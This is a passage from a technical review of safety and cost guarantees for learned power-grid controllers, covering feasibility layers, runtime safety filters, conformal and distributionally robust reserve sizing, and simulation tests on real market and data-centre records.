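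The thesis gives a second algorithm, which guarantees only that cost never exceeds the baseline's, despite the ramp limits. It calculates the most it could lose while ramping back to the baseline, and moves towards the advice only as far as its past savings would cover that loss. Suppose following the advice could cost up to $100 a step more than the baseline, and the weight on the advice can change by one percentage point per step. Returning from a 20% weight could lose up to $190, so the controller must already have saved that much. Returning from a 100% weight could lose up to $4,950. The analysis assumes that the advice never exceeds the generators' capacities, so this guarantee doesn't cover the shortfalls in the table.

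### Strict limits on storage and wear

In *Online Smoothed Demand Management*, Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues (2025) included storage limits in a problem with a cost guarantee. A data centre buys power at changing prices and can store it in a battery. It must serve some demand at once and the rest by a deadline, while keeping the battery's charge between zero and its capacity. Their algorithm, PAAD, treats each new piece of demand as a small buying problem with its own threshold price, then adds up the purchases. It has the best possible competitive ratio for the problem, and a trained version keeps a certified worst-case ratio.

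PAAD respects the storage limits because Lechowicz and colleagues assume that the site can always buy enough from the grid to meet all demand due at that moment. They point out that without this assumption, an algorithm can reach a position from which no feasible decision exists. They do not limit the rate of buying, but they add a cost for changing it. The theorem therefore does not cover a data centre with 50 MW of urgent demand, an empty battery and a 40 MW grid connection, or any isolated microgrid.

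*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Rasmussen, 2026) sets a strict limit on battery wear. Operators usually allow a battery to lose 20% to 30% of its original capacity over its life. Each day, the algorithm considers only plans that stay within the remaining allowance and chooses the one with the highest revenue after subtracting a price for wear. The limit therefore holds even if the advice about the right price is wrong. If the price is too low, the battery uses up its allowance early and the owner loses revenue for the rest of the period.

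The charge level causes more trouble here than the wear. Two algorithms that end a day with different amounts of energy have different options the next morning, so their revenues are hard to compare. Umenberger and Rasmussen suggest requiring the battery to end each day at a set level, such as half full, which they describe as common practice.

Grid operators can also plan for ramp limits in advance. *Locational Marginal Pricing for Adaptive Robust Look-Ahead Dispatch with Casual Affine Recourse* (2026) tests a look-ahead dispatch method that covers a range of forecast errors and sets in advance how each generator will respond to them. In a simulation of continuous operation with ten generators, the method shed no load and broke no ramp limit. When the ramp limits were cut to a fifth of their listed values, the most cautious setting raised the current cost by 0.62% and moved current output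 by 336 MW on average. The method builds reserve into the schedule, which protects against errors only within the range the operator chose.

### Output layers that can only produce feasible dispatch

A designer can prevent the learned policy from outputting a dispatch that violates the limits, instead of penalizing violations. Ordinary neural networks can easily keep each output between −1 and 1, which confines the outputs to a box. A gauge map turns a point in this box into a dispatch that respects the limits. It starts from a dispatch known to be inside the limits and moves in the direction given by the network's output. For example, if the output is 60% of the way from the center of the box to its edge, the dispatch is 60% of the way from the starting point to the boundary in that direction.

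Suppose a generator may run between 40 and 90 kW and the known safe point is 60 kW. An output of 0.5 becomes 75 kW, halfway from 60 to 90. An output of −0.5 becomes 50 kW, and even a badly wrong network can't ask for 95 kW. With many generators, the formula is

G(v) = (‖v‖ / γ(v)) · v

where v is the network's output, ‖v‖ is its largest entry in absolute value, and γ(v) is the factor by which the feasible set would have to grow or shrink for v to lie exactly on its edge. The set is measured from the safe point, and the result is added to that point. For linear limits γ takes only a division per limit.

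RobustML's learned policy uses a gauge map in its last layer to enforce the turbines' capacities and the balance of electricity and steam. Greedy control satisfies the same limits. RobustML always carries out either the learned dispatch or the greedy one unchanged, so it satisfies them too. The cost theorem plays no part in enforcing these limits.

The gauge map needs a convex set of feasible dispatches and a point strictly inside it. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022) adds a stage that finds such a point before the map runs. On/off decisions make the set non-convex. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) trains a policy that switches a generator on when the policy's output exceeds 0.5, and requires power balance and line limits to hold only with a chosen probability. The designer must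 also know the limits explicitly. When Chen trained a policy for a real co-generation plant, a neural network was the only available description of most of its limits. The gauge map could enforce the steam balance, but training could only penalize violations of the other limits.

*End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) uses a simpler repair layer for large grids. If the neural network's dispatch falls short of demand, the layer raises every generator by the same fraction of its spare capacity. For example, three 10 MW generators running at 8, 6 and 4 MW have 12 MW of spare capacity. If demand is 24 MW, they are 6 MW short, so each uses half of its spare capacity and they end at 9, 8 and 7 MW. A second layer enforces the reserve requirement. The method works on grids with up to 30,000 buses and trains in under an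 hour.

The balance guarantee holds whenever total capacity exceeds demand, but the layers do not enforce line ratings. Chen and colleagues instead penalise overloads, as US operators do in their market dispatch. On a congested grid, this has the same problem as the first example, because it puts a price on the harm rather than preventing it.

### Why a feasible step can lead to a dead end

A layer can include ramp limits by narrowing each generator's range according to its last output. This makes the next step feasible but doesn't guarantee that the one after it will be, as the microgrid's drop to 60 kW shows.

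The remedy is to restrict the controller to states from which it can always keep meeting the physical limits, which engineers call a robust controlled-invariant set. If net load never exceeds 100 kW and the generator can raise its output by up to 30 kW a step, the set consists of all outputs from 70 to 100 kW. Under a clear sky, staying in this set wastes 10 kWh an hour, or $2 of fuel.

In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) used this idea to control grid frequency with batteries and wind turbines. They computed the set in advance, together with a simple linear controller that keeps the system inside it. At each step, their method finds all the actions that would keep the system in the set for every disturbance in an assumed range. It then uses a gauge map, with the linear controller's action as the starting point, to convert the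 network's output into one of them. In simulations of a nine-bus grid, the learned policy had a lower cost than safe linear controllers with the same guarantee.

The guarantee depends on a linear model with DC power flow, disturbances inside the assumed range and a safe starting state. Tabas and Zhang note that an engineer can treat model errors as extra disturbances. This widens the range and shrinks the safe set, and if the range is wide enough, no safe set may exist. A disturbance outside the range, such as the loss of a large generator, can push the system out of the safe set, where the method provides no safe action.

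### Projection and full solvers

Projection, the small optimisation that removed the overloads in ML-OPF-Bench's congested test, corrects a neural network's output. It guarantees that the corrected output meets the limits included in the optimisation, as the optimisation models them.

With a DC model, the correction is a convex problem that a solver can reliably complete, but the model only approximates the real AC grid. Suppose the correction puts 100 MW on a line rated at 100 MVA, the combined limit for real and reactive power. If the line also carries 30 MVAr of reactive power, which DC-OPF ignores, its true loading is √(100² + 30²) ≈ 104 MVA, about 4% above its rating. Lowering the limit in the model to 95 MW would reduce the true loading to about 99.6 MVA, assuming the same reactive power.

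Projection is especially vulnerable to such errors because projected points tend to lie on the boundary of the feasible set. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (2022) contrasts this with the gauge map, which spreads points through the interior. The gauge map's advantage is smaller in dispatch, where the cheapest plan often runs some line or generator at its limit.

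An AC projection would avoid the modelling error, but the problem is nonconvex and the solver can fail. Some recovery methods run only an AC power flow calculation, which finds voltages and reactive power to match the predicted dispatch, but Chen and colleagues point out that the result can still overload lines. Solving the entire AC problem again enforces all the limits when the solver succeeds, but it did not always succeed in ML-OPF-Bench.

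### Safety filters that watch the next step

A runtime safety filter lets the learned controller act until its next action would be dangerous. In the Simplex architecture, which *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes as widely used in control, a high-performance controller runs the system and a backup takes over when needed. RobustML has the same two parts but chooses between them by comparing their costs so far. A Simplex design checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the proposed action.

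The choice of backup matters much more for Simplex than for RobustML, whose theorem holds for any baseline. Simplex needs a backup proved safe from a known set of states. Greedy control does not meet this requirement in the ramp-limited microgrid, because it follows net load down to 60 kW on its own. A version that never goes below 70 kW would meet it, and the filter would switch to that version whenever the policy proposed less than 70 kW.

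Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied the idea to the voltage of a solar inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the microgrid. The backup is a conventional droop controller, which adjusts voltage in proportion to the power imbalance. They proved this controller safe with a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot become negative while the backup is in control. In the microgrid with ramp limits, h could be the generator's output minus 70 kW.

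Every 3.2 milliseconds, the filter estimates what h will be one step later if it allows the neural network's action. It subtracts the largest error the estimate could have and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the voltage or current might leave its operating range during the step. The neural network regains control once h is large compared with its rate of change. This condition is a rule of thumb, but it doesn't affect safety because the filter checks every action the network proposes.

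The tests used an industry-standard power simulator and required the voltage to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV. In one, a deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage, and the filter intervened about three steps before the limit. In another, Damare and colleagues searched 100,000 starting states for small changes to the network's input that would make it fail. They found 8, 6 and 5 such cases in three microgrid layouts. The network alone broke the voltage limit in all 19 cases, but never did so with the filter. The filter also had little effect on performance, since it never intervened in the ordinary runs. In those runs, the network settled the voltage in 67.5 milliseconds on average in the simplest layout, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller.

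The proof assumes that the equations describing the microgrid are exact. The average voltage in the equations differed from the simulator's by 0.04% to 0.12%, depending on the layout. That is small next to a 3% tolerance, but the proof does not allow for it, and Damare and colleagues leave noise and uncertain dynamics to future work. They also excluded runs in which the battery switches between charging and discharging. The certificate covers only the voltage of one inverter, so it does not guarantee that the microgrid will have enough energy in the evening.

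### When no feasible dispatch exists

All of these methods assume that a safe action exists. In a real shortage there may be none, and the methods then behave differently.

| Method | Limits it enforces | Model behind the guarantee | If no feasible action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge map | any convex limits included in the set | usually DC or another linear model | no safe starting point, so no output |
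| Repair layers | supply balance and reserve | generator capacities | the formula asks for more than full output |
| Projection | all limits in the optimisation | DC, or AC if the solver succeeds | the solver finds no answer |
| Recovery with a full solver | all limits in the AC problem | AC, if the solver succeeds | the solver finds no answer |
| Barrier-certificate filter | the limits in the certificate | exact equations of the system | the backup runs without a guarantee |

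An operator still needs a dispatch in that situation. Operators' optimisers already produce one by relaxing limits at a penalty price, but this turns strict limits back into costs when the limits matter most. The penalties then determine whether the solver overloads a line or cuts off customers, and the cost theorems don't show how to set them.

It is therefore useful to know in advance how close a grid is to having no feasible dispatch. In *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, Chevalier and Wheeler (2025) searched for the smallest change in customers' demand that leaves a grid with no feasible dispatch. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each bus, so a 5 MW change at each of four buses has a size of 10 MW.

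The search has two parts. The first looks for a small harmful change in demand, using a theorem called Farkas' lemma. Under this theorem, a set of linear limits cannot all be satisfied if and only if some weighted combination of them is a contradiction. The second looks for a rule by which generators could respond to changes in demand, and calculates how large a change that rule can handle without breaking any limit. The grid's true margin is at most the size of the harmful change and at least the size the rule can handle. If the two sizes are equal, they give the exact margin.

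The upper and lower bounds on the smallest harmful change agreed to within 1% on six of seven test grids. The smallest harmful change was 12 MW on a 30-bus grid and about 42 MW on a 14-bus grid. On the 118-bus grid, the bounds were still 64 and 76 MW after half an hour of computing. The method will not scale well to grids with thousands of buses.

On the 57-bus grid, the smallest harmful change slightly raised demand at some buses and slightly lowered it at others. These changes partly cancel in the total, so a forecast of total demand could look accurate while the grid moved to a point with no feasible dispatch.

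A DC projection always has a solution when the change is smaller than the margin. However, the search lets generators move anywhere in their range, and adding ramp limits would either shrink the margin or leave it unchanged.

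## Statistical guarantees when the distribution shifts

A 12 MW margin on a 30-bus grid is useful to an operator who knows how often demand will differ from the forecast by more than that. The worst-case proofs in earlier sections don't show how often this happens, because they treat every allowed error alike. Statistical methods use past records to estimate how often errors of each size occur, and guarantee that a limit will hold with a stated probability.

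### How conformal prediction sizes a reserve

Conformal prediction turns any forecast into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, known as its coverage. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the standard version. A microgrid operator who wants enough reserve 95% of the time would apply it like this:

1. Take 99 past forecasts for days outside the model's training data. Score each one by how far demand exceeded the forecast, with a negative score if demand fell short.
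2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the 95th. Suppose it is 12 kW.
4. Hold 12 kW of reserve above the next forecast.

If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked. In 95 of those places it is no larger than 12 kW. The argument uses only ranks, so it works for any model and any pattern of errors, though a bad model gets a wide range.

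Errors in neighbouring regions tend to move together, so a larger grid needs reserve for combinations of errors. In *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, Shen, Chao and colleagues (2026) apply the method to 15 errors at once, for demand, solar and wind in each of five regions. They draw an ellipsoid around zero error, and each zone of the grid holds enough reserve for the worst combination inside the ellipsoid. They train the ellipsoid's shape to reduce the cost of dispatch, then set its size by conformal prediction on separate records. Each record's score is how far the ellipsoid must grow to reach it.

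The test used a 118-bus grid with ten zones and four years of synthetic errors modelled on German and US data. An ellipsoid shaped by the ordinary correlations between errors required 1,572 MW of reserve, and dispatch cost $100,496 an hour. The learned shape required 977 MW and reduced the dispatch cost by 4.8%, to $95,683 an hour. The 15 errors affect only ten zonal requirements, so some combinations cancel out in every zone, and an ellipsoid can be wide in those directions without requiring more reserve.

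The target was 95% coverage, but the learned ellipsoid covered 97% of the test hours and the ordinary one 98%. The ellipsoids were sized on records from one five-month period and tested on the next, so the test season was probably milder. A harsher season could as easily have followed.

Conformal prediction can also protect transmission lines. Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar (2026), in *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies*, use the fact that automatic controls share each forecast error among generators in fixed proportions. A given error then changes the flow on a line by the same amount whatever the schedule, so past errors can be used to set how much of each line's rating to keep free. In simulation, this greatly reduced overloads for a modest rise in cost.

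### What 95% coverage allows

CAISO dispatches its grid every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At 95% coverage, the actual value falls outside the forecast range in an average of 14.4 of those intervals, or 72 minutes a day. The guarantee allows these misses to be spread out, which reserves and governors can handle routinely, but it equally allows fourteen in a row, which is more than an hour of shortage.

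Coverage is also an average over all conditions. A method's intervals could miss every outcome on the ten coldest days of the year and still reach 95% by containing 97.7% of outcomes on the other days. A 1 MW miss also counts the same as a 5,000 MW miss.

### Where the promise fails

The ranking argument needs past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Errors are exchangeable if they are independent and conditions do not change. On the first day of a record cold spell, the new error is much more likely to rank near the top, so the argument fails.

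Suppose past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 kW, so that 8.2 kW of reserve covers 95% of them. If the spread of the errors doubles, the share that the reserve fails to cover rises from 5% to about 21%. If the forecast instead becomes 5 kW too low on average, that share rises to about 26%.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) sets out a formula for how much coverage a shift can cost, building on *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). With a target miss rate of α,

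coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w_i · d_i

where w_i is the weight on past record i and d_i measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if record i and the new one swapped places. If half the weight is on old records with d_i = 0.2 and the recent ones have d_i = 0, the guarantee drops from 95% to 85%. Ignoring the old records restores it but leaves fewer to learn from. The operator has to choose the weights without knowing the distances, and on the first day of a shift even yesterday's record may be far from today's conditions.

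### Correcting the range after each miss

Gibbs and Candès dropped the exchangeability assumption with a method called adaptive conformal inference. It replaces the fixed α with an allowed miss rate α_t that changes after every step:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ · (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α at 5% and the γ of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers α_t by 0.00475, which requires more reserve, and each success raises it by 0.00025.

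If α_t falls below zero, the method makes the range infinite. An infinite range can't miss, so α_t rises again. This keeps α_t close to the interval from 0 to 1, which limits how far the average miss rate over T steps can be from its target:

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γ · T)

The limit holds for any sequence of errors. With a starting value of 5%, it is 66 percentage points after one day of five-minute intervals and 0.2 percentage points after a year.

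An infinite range does no harm in a forecast, but an operator cannot schedule enough reserve to cover one. Eleven misses in a row, which take less than an hour, push α_t from 5% to below zero, and the method then requires unlimited reserve. Once the operator caps the reserve at what its plants can supply, the theorem no longer applies. The method would not have helped Texas in February 2021, when too few plants were working.

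Keeping long-run coverage very close to its target makes forecast ranges worse on ordinary days too. A perfectly calibrated 95% range would miss about 5,256 five-minute intervals in a year, typically give or take 71. A rule that had to stay within ten of that total would cut reserve after a period with few misses to allow more of them. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method avoids this harm, up to constant factors, only if the deviation it permits in the average miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T. The limit for a fixed γ shrinks as 1/T, which is too fast. Their method uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the total number of misses is about to leave the permitted band.

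### Two years of reserves in Texas

Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez tested these methods on ERCOT data in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (2026). They trained a model on data from 2022 and 2023 to predict a 90% range for the gap between forecast and actual net load, then ran it on 2024 and 2025 data, retraining it monthly. Upward reserve covers net load above the forecast, and downward reserve covers net load below it.

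| Method | Too little upward reserve | Too little downward reserve | Average reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 9.3% of hours | 5.0% | 7,535 MW |
| One adaptive miss rate | about 6.4% | about 3.3% | 8,542 MW |
| Separate rates for up and down | 4.9% | 4.6% | 8,571 MW |
| Separate rates for each hour of the day as well | 5.0% | 4.7% | 8,771 MW |

Even with monthly retraining, the model alone covered only 85.8% of hours. A single adaptive rate restored coverage to 90%, but about two thirds of its misses left the grid short of power. Using separate rates for shortages and surpluses fixed this with almost no extra reserve. Ordinary conformal prediction, recalculated daily from the last 100 days, matched the total coverage of the single adaptive rate, so most of the best methods' benefit came from treating shortages and surpluses separately.

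The theorem guarantees much less than these results show. With one update a day, the published bound still lets the average miss rate differ from its target by up to 26 percentage points after 731 days. The identity behind the bound gives a tighter limit on excess misses. If α_t starts at 5%, the average miss rate over the same period can't exceed about 6.6%, provided the operator can always schedule as much reserve as the method requires.

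The method also reacts slowly. ERCOT's day-ahead inputs are due at 10 a.m. the day before, so Monday's errors first affect Wednesday's reserves. Even if the reserve fell short in every hour of a day, α_t would drop only from 5% to 4.5%. Adding that day's errors to the 100-day record raises the reserve a little more, and the two changes together move it from the 95th percentile of earlier errors to about the 96.5th. The method can therefore follow gradual drift, but a storm like Elliott would be over before the reserve rose much.

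Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues also controlled the size of misses, measured as the average amount of net load beyond the reserve, with a target of at most 55 MW for shortages. Reserves tuned on the earlier years left 73 MW uncovered, while the adaptive version left 57 MW with 5.3% less total reserve, because it moved reserve from the downward to the upward side. The theorem for this version applies to an average in which each miss counts only up to a cap, which they set at the largest gap between forecast and actual net load in 2022 and 2023.

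### Preparing for a range of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation prepares for a wider set of conditions before any misses occur. The planner starts with past forecast errors, considers every distribution within a chosen distance of them, and picks the dispatch with the lowest expected cost under the worst one. The distance is usually the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which past errors would have to change to produce the new distribution. Making every error 5 MW larger gives a distance of 5 MW, and so does making one error in a hundred 500 MW larger.

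*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies this to prices. A virtual power plant is a group of small generators, batteries and flexible loads that runs as one plant. For each step,

worst-case expected cost = average cost at past prices + ε · |exposure to the price|

where ε is the distance. If the plant plans to buy 10 MWh, past prices average $50 and ε is $2, the worst case is $520 instead of $500. The controller therefore trades less with the market.

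The same idea can protect a physical limit. *Certified Safety Radii in Forecast-Error Space* (2026) requires the probability of breaking a grid-stability limit to stay below a chosen level for every distribution within the distance. With a 5% level and a distance of 1 MW, the worst 5% of past errors must still be at least 20 MW from the limit on average. Breaking the limit in more than 5% of cases would mean moving at least those errors over it, and an average shift of 1 MW across all cases is only enough to move 5% of them by an average of 20 MW.

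Planners can set the distance by testing several values on past data and keeping the one that best balances cost and protection. Alternatively, they can use a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far a sample is likely to be from the distribution it came from. *Joint Planning and Operations of Wind Power under Decision-dependent Uncertainty* (2025) takes the second approach, which gives a region that contains the true distribution with high confidence. This approach requires extreme errors to be rare enough, and the distance shrinks as records accumulate. It protects against having too few records but assumes that those records come from the distribution that will apply tomorrow, so to cover a shift, planners have to judge how large it might be.

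Winter Storm Elliott shows a limit of this kind of guarantee. PJM's demand forecast for 23 December 2022 was at least 9,000 MW too low. Averaged over a year of daily errors, that miss shifts the distribution by a distance of only 9,000/365 ≈ 25 MW. A guarantee that covers a distance of 25 MW therefore allows for the miss, but gives it the weight of one day in 365 in the expected cost. For a planner preparing for that particular day, the true distribution was about 9,000 MW away, and covering a distance that large would require enormous reserves on every ordinary day.

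Planners also try to make the method less cautious. *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch* (2026) considers only distributions within a known physical range. This excludes impossible demand, but also any real demand outside the range. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) separates normal from extreme scenarios and adds a second measure of distance.

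### A guarantee for a learned policy

Risk-limiting dispatch is a two-stage problem. The operator schedules generation a day ahead, then covers any shortfall in real time by buying power at a higher price or cutting off customers at a penalty. Chen and Qin (2024), in *Neural Risk Limiting Dispatch in Power Networks*, trained a neural network to choose the day-ahead schedule, using the total cost of both stages as the objective. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected cost exceeds that of the best network of the same design by at most

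[ 4 · (2W)^(K − 1/2) · C · X + √(2 ln(2/δ)) ] / √M

M is the number of past records, K is the number of layers, W is a limit on the network's weights, X is a limit on the size of its inputs, and C is how steeply costs change with the schedule. Quadrupling the number of records halves the bound, and each extra layer multiplies its first term by 2W.

On a 300-bus grid, the network's average cost was 1.46% above the optimum, compared with 3.07% for forecasting first and then optimising, and 5.54% for a network trained to imitate past optimal decisions. But one formula generated both the training and the test records, so the simulation included no shift. The proof also requires independent records from a single distribution. Chen and Qin suggest removing trends from the data first, which would help with steady growth in demand but not with an unprecedented storm. The guarantee covers expected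 cost, so it doesn't separately limit unserved energy.

### Forecasts that state their own reliability

Some methods combine a statistical promise with a worst-case bound. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, assume that the forecast is right with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst expected ratio to the optimum is then

(1 − δ) × consistency + δ × robustness

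and for the standard ski-rental rule the best trust parameter is λ = √(δ/(1 − δ)), or 1 if that is smaller.

The same calculation gives the same λ for the site with its own generator, where the two sources break even at 50 hours. If a forecast of more than 50 hours is right 90% of the time, λ is 1/3 and the site switches to the grid after about 17 hours. Consistency is 1.17, robustness is 2.5 and the expected ratio is at most 1.3, compared with 1.5 for a site that ignores forecasts. If the forecast is actually wrong 40% of the time, the expected ratio can reach 1.7, which is worse than ignoring the forecast. It still can't exceed 2.5, because the robustness bound doesn't depend on the stated reliability.

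Using the forecast's value as well as its reliability improves the guarantee. For $100 skis that rent for $1 a day and a 110-day forecast that is right 90% of the time, the standard rule buys on day 33 and has an expected ratio of at most 1.6. The optimal fixed rule of Sun, Huang and colleagues waits until day 110, because renting for 110 days costs only $10 more than buying at once. Its expected ratio is at most 1.2.

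A conformal range can be too wide to help when the outcome is hard to predict. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the season will last more than 100 days, it usually has to include both answers. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) instead uses calibrated probabilities, where events forecast at 90% happen 90% of the time. Its skier rents for the full 100 days unless the probability of a long season is above 80%. At 90%, the skier buys after 33 days. With perfect calibration, the expected ratio is never above 1.8. If the probabilities may be off by 0.1, the bound for a 90% forecast rises from 1.6 to 2.09, slightly worse than the 2 a skier can guarantee without a forecast.

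An expected ratio can hide bad outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (Christianson, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the expected cost with conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The battery owner who sells one charge at a single price can guarantee a ratio of 3.16 with a fixed rule, and can improve the expected ratio by randomising. But if the owner judges a rule by its worst half of outcomes, or any smaller share, randomising gives no better guarantee than the fixed rule. This measure covers only the risk from the algorithm's random choices, because the analysis still assumes the worst possible prices. An owner worried about a rare price crash would need a different measure.

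### Comparing the two kinds of guarantee

Worst-case bounds require correct limits on what can happen, such as the highest price. Statistical guarantees depend mostly on correct assumptions about how often things happen, which are harder for an operator to check before a storm.

| Method | What must be true | Caution on an ordinary day | If it isn't true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to a baseline (RobustML) | physical limits and current demand are known | small, until the policy's losses build up | no limit on cost |
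| Buying under price limits (PAWS) | prices stay in a known range | a wide range forces early buying | cost rises with every dollar above the range |
| Conformal prediction | past and future errors are exchangeable | reserve at a chosen percentile | miss rate rises by an unknown amount |
| Adaptive conformal inference | reserve can grow without limit | similar, adjusted after each miss | misses can continue |
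| Distributionally robust optimisation | true distribution is within the distance | grows with the distance | no guarantee |
| Neural risk-limiting dispatch | independent records from one distribution | no added margin | no guarantee |
| Advice with stated reliability | the stated reliability is correct | depends on that reliability | expected ratio rises, up to the robustness bound |

In the generator example with λ at 1/3, the worst-case bound is 2.5, while the expected ratio is at most 1.3. An operator who needs protection every day has to plan around 2.5, but one who repeats the decision hundreds of times and trusts the forecast's record can plan around 1.3.

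An operator can detect that a statistical guarantee has failed by counting misses, the outcomes that fall outside the forecast range. If misses were independent, a 95% range would produce about 14 a day, give or take 4, so 40 in one day would be a clear warning. Real misses cluster even in normal conditions, so the operator would need a higher threshold and would take longer to detect the shift.

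## Simulation tests of protected controllers

Researchers have tested many of the wrappers from the earlier sections in simulation, running several controllers with the same demand, weather and prices. The bills were usually far below the proved limits. But the researchers chose what would go wrong in each run, and few of their choices resembled a winter storm.

### A power plant with noisy forecasts

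Christianson and colleagues tested RobustML on a simulated version of the four-turbine plant. The simulation uses neural networks to model the real plant's behaviour, so its fuel costs are estimates.

The learned policy imitates MPC that looks ahead six of the plant's 15-minute intervals, or 90 minutes. In normal conditions, the protected controller cost 10–15% less than the greedy baseline.

Christianson and colleagues then added independent Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) to every forecast in the lookahead. The policy cost less than greedy control up to a standard deviation σ of about 30, but this advantage disappeared as σ rose towards 100. Greedy control uses no forecasts, so the noise didn't affect it. RobustML's recovery depended on its trust parameters.

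| ε = δ | Proved limit as a multiple of the policy's cost | Policy's total ÷ baseline's total needed to switch | Result under heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | more than 10 | stayed too close to the failing policy |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | more than 2.5 | stayed too close to the failing policy |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | more than 1.43 | nearly matched or beat greedy control |
| 1.0 | 3 | more than 1 | nearly matched or beat greedy control |

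The settings with the tightest limit relative to the policy did worst, because staying close to a failing policy raises costs. The controller recovered at 0.7 but not at 0.4, so the noisy policy probably cost between 1.4 and 2.5 times as much as greedy control for much of the test. Even at 0.7, the controller would not correct a milder failure, such as a policy that always cost 1.3 times as much as the baseline.

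At 1.0, protection costs nothing on a day when the policy leads throughout.

Christianson and colleagues also added wind power to the simulated system. The policy's advantage over greedy control grew up to 200 MW of wind, where frequent ramping makes lookahead more valuable, and shrank as wind approached 400 MW. RobustML at 1.0 had a lower average cost than both the policy and greedy control at every level of wind.

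The theorem doesn't promise that RobustML will cost less than both the policy and greedy control, but this is possible when costs are averaged over several runs. Suppose the policy costs $90 on one day and $120 on the next, while greedy control costs $100 on both. The policy averages $105 and greedy control averages $100, but a controller that followed the cheaper one each day would average $95. RobustML would lose part of that gain while it collected evidence about which was cheaper.

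Independent noise may make this test too easy or too hard. A replanning controller corrects for it more easily than for the persistent errors of the winter storms. But real forecasts are fairly smooth, so a jagged one may disrupt a neural network's output more than a smooth forecast with a larger error would. The paper defines the noise with the same σ for temperature, pressure, humidity and demand, so a σ of 30 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage error in demand.

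The noise and wind tests compare RobustML with the policy and greedy control but not with MPC, although MPC is fast enough to run this plant.

Beyond Limits, a company that employs or employed three of the paper's authors, paid for part of the work and had a role in the study design, data collection and final manuscript. The other funders whose roles are stated had no part in those steps. The code, models and data are public, so other researchers can repeat the test.

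### Advice from past demand and market prices

Two tests of electricity buyers use real records instead of artificial noise. In one, Lee and colleagues tested their rule for a site with its own generator on server-load records from more than 300 US data centres run by Akamai, which delivers web content. They added New York electricity prices from 2018 and wind data, which made the remaining demand harder to predict. The generator could cover about 60% of demand. Its cost per unit equalled the highest grid price, and the peak-demand price was about 100 times as high.

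The simulations ran 30 trials at each of 338 locations, with renewables at 30%. The rule that uses no advice never exceeded its guarantee of about 1.85 times the optimal cost, but it cost more than 1.6 times the optimum at over 80% of locations. Whenever the grid turns out to be the better choice, that rule has already wasted money on the generator equal to the peak charge.

A purely data-driven algorithm, which relies entirely on its forecast, did better at most locations but much worse at some. In one set of trials, about 60% of the trials cost no more than 1.25 times the optimum, but the worst cost more than twice the optimum. The share of its worst-case results above the 1.85 guarantee rose from 20% to 40% as renewables rose from 30% to 50%. The advised rule clearly beat both alternatives when Lee and colleagues chose its trust parameter well.

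They also tested ramp limits, which their proof leaves out. They ran the rule as usual, then moved its output to the nearest level the generator could reach. The advised rule still cost less than the rule without advice. In this problem a slow generator can't cause a shortage, because the grid supplies whatever the generator doesn't. But the modified rule has no proved bound. Zhao and colleagues point out that, in general, an operational safeguard becomes a guarantee only after an analysis of the specific problem.

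Bibbens and colleagues tested peak-aware trading on about 600,000 price records from California, Texas, New England and the mid-Atlantic states, mostly from 2020 to 2024. A simulated buyer had to acquire a fixed amount of energy within 96 fifteen-minute intervals. As advice, it received the schedule that would have been cheapest at the day-ahead prices.

The results are averages over 1,000 random days per region. The algorithms that used the advice came within about 20% of the optimum on average. PAWS-DA, the protected algorithm, performed almost identically to blind advice-following at a high-trust setting and came close to it at a middle one. At the middle setting, PAWS-DA's ratio to the optimum was about 22% lower than the ratio for an equal blend of the advice and PAWS. The peak charge accounted for more of the variation between algorithms than energy prices did.

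The day-ahead advice was already close to optimal, so these results mainly show how much protection worsens performance when the forecast is good. The peak charge is also less realistic than the prices, because the test treats one day as a full billing period and sets C, the charge for buying everything in one interval, at half the highest assumed energy price.

A real charge of $15 per kW a month, spread over thirty days, would add $2,000 to the daily cost of buying 1 MWh in a single 15-minute interval. Bibbens and colleagues found that all the algorithms came closer to the optimum as the peak charge grew, but moved further from it as the horizon lengthened. A real bill has both a larger charge and a longer horizon than the simulations, so it is unclear whether the algorithms would come closer to the optimum in practice.

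### Choosing how much to trust the advice

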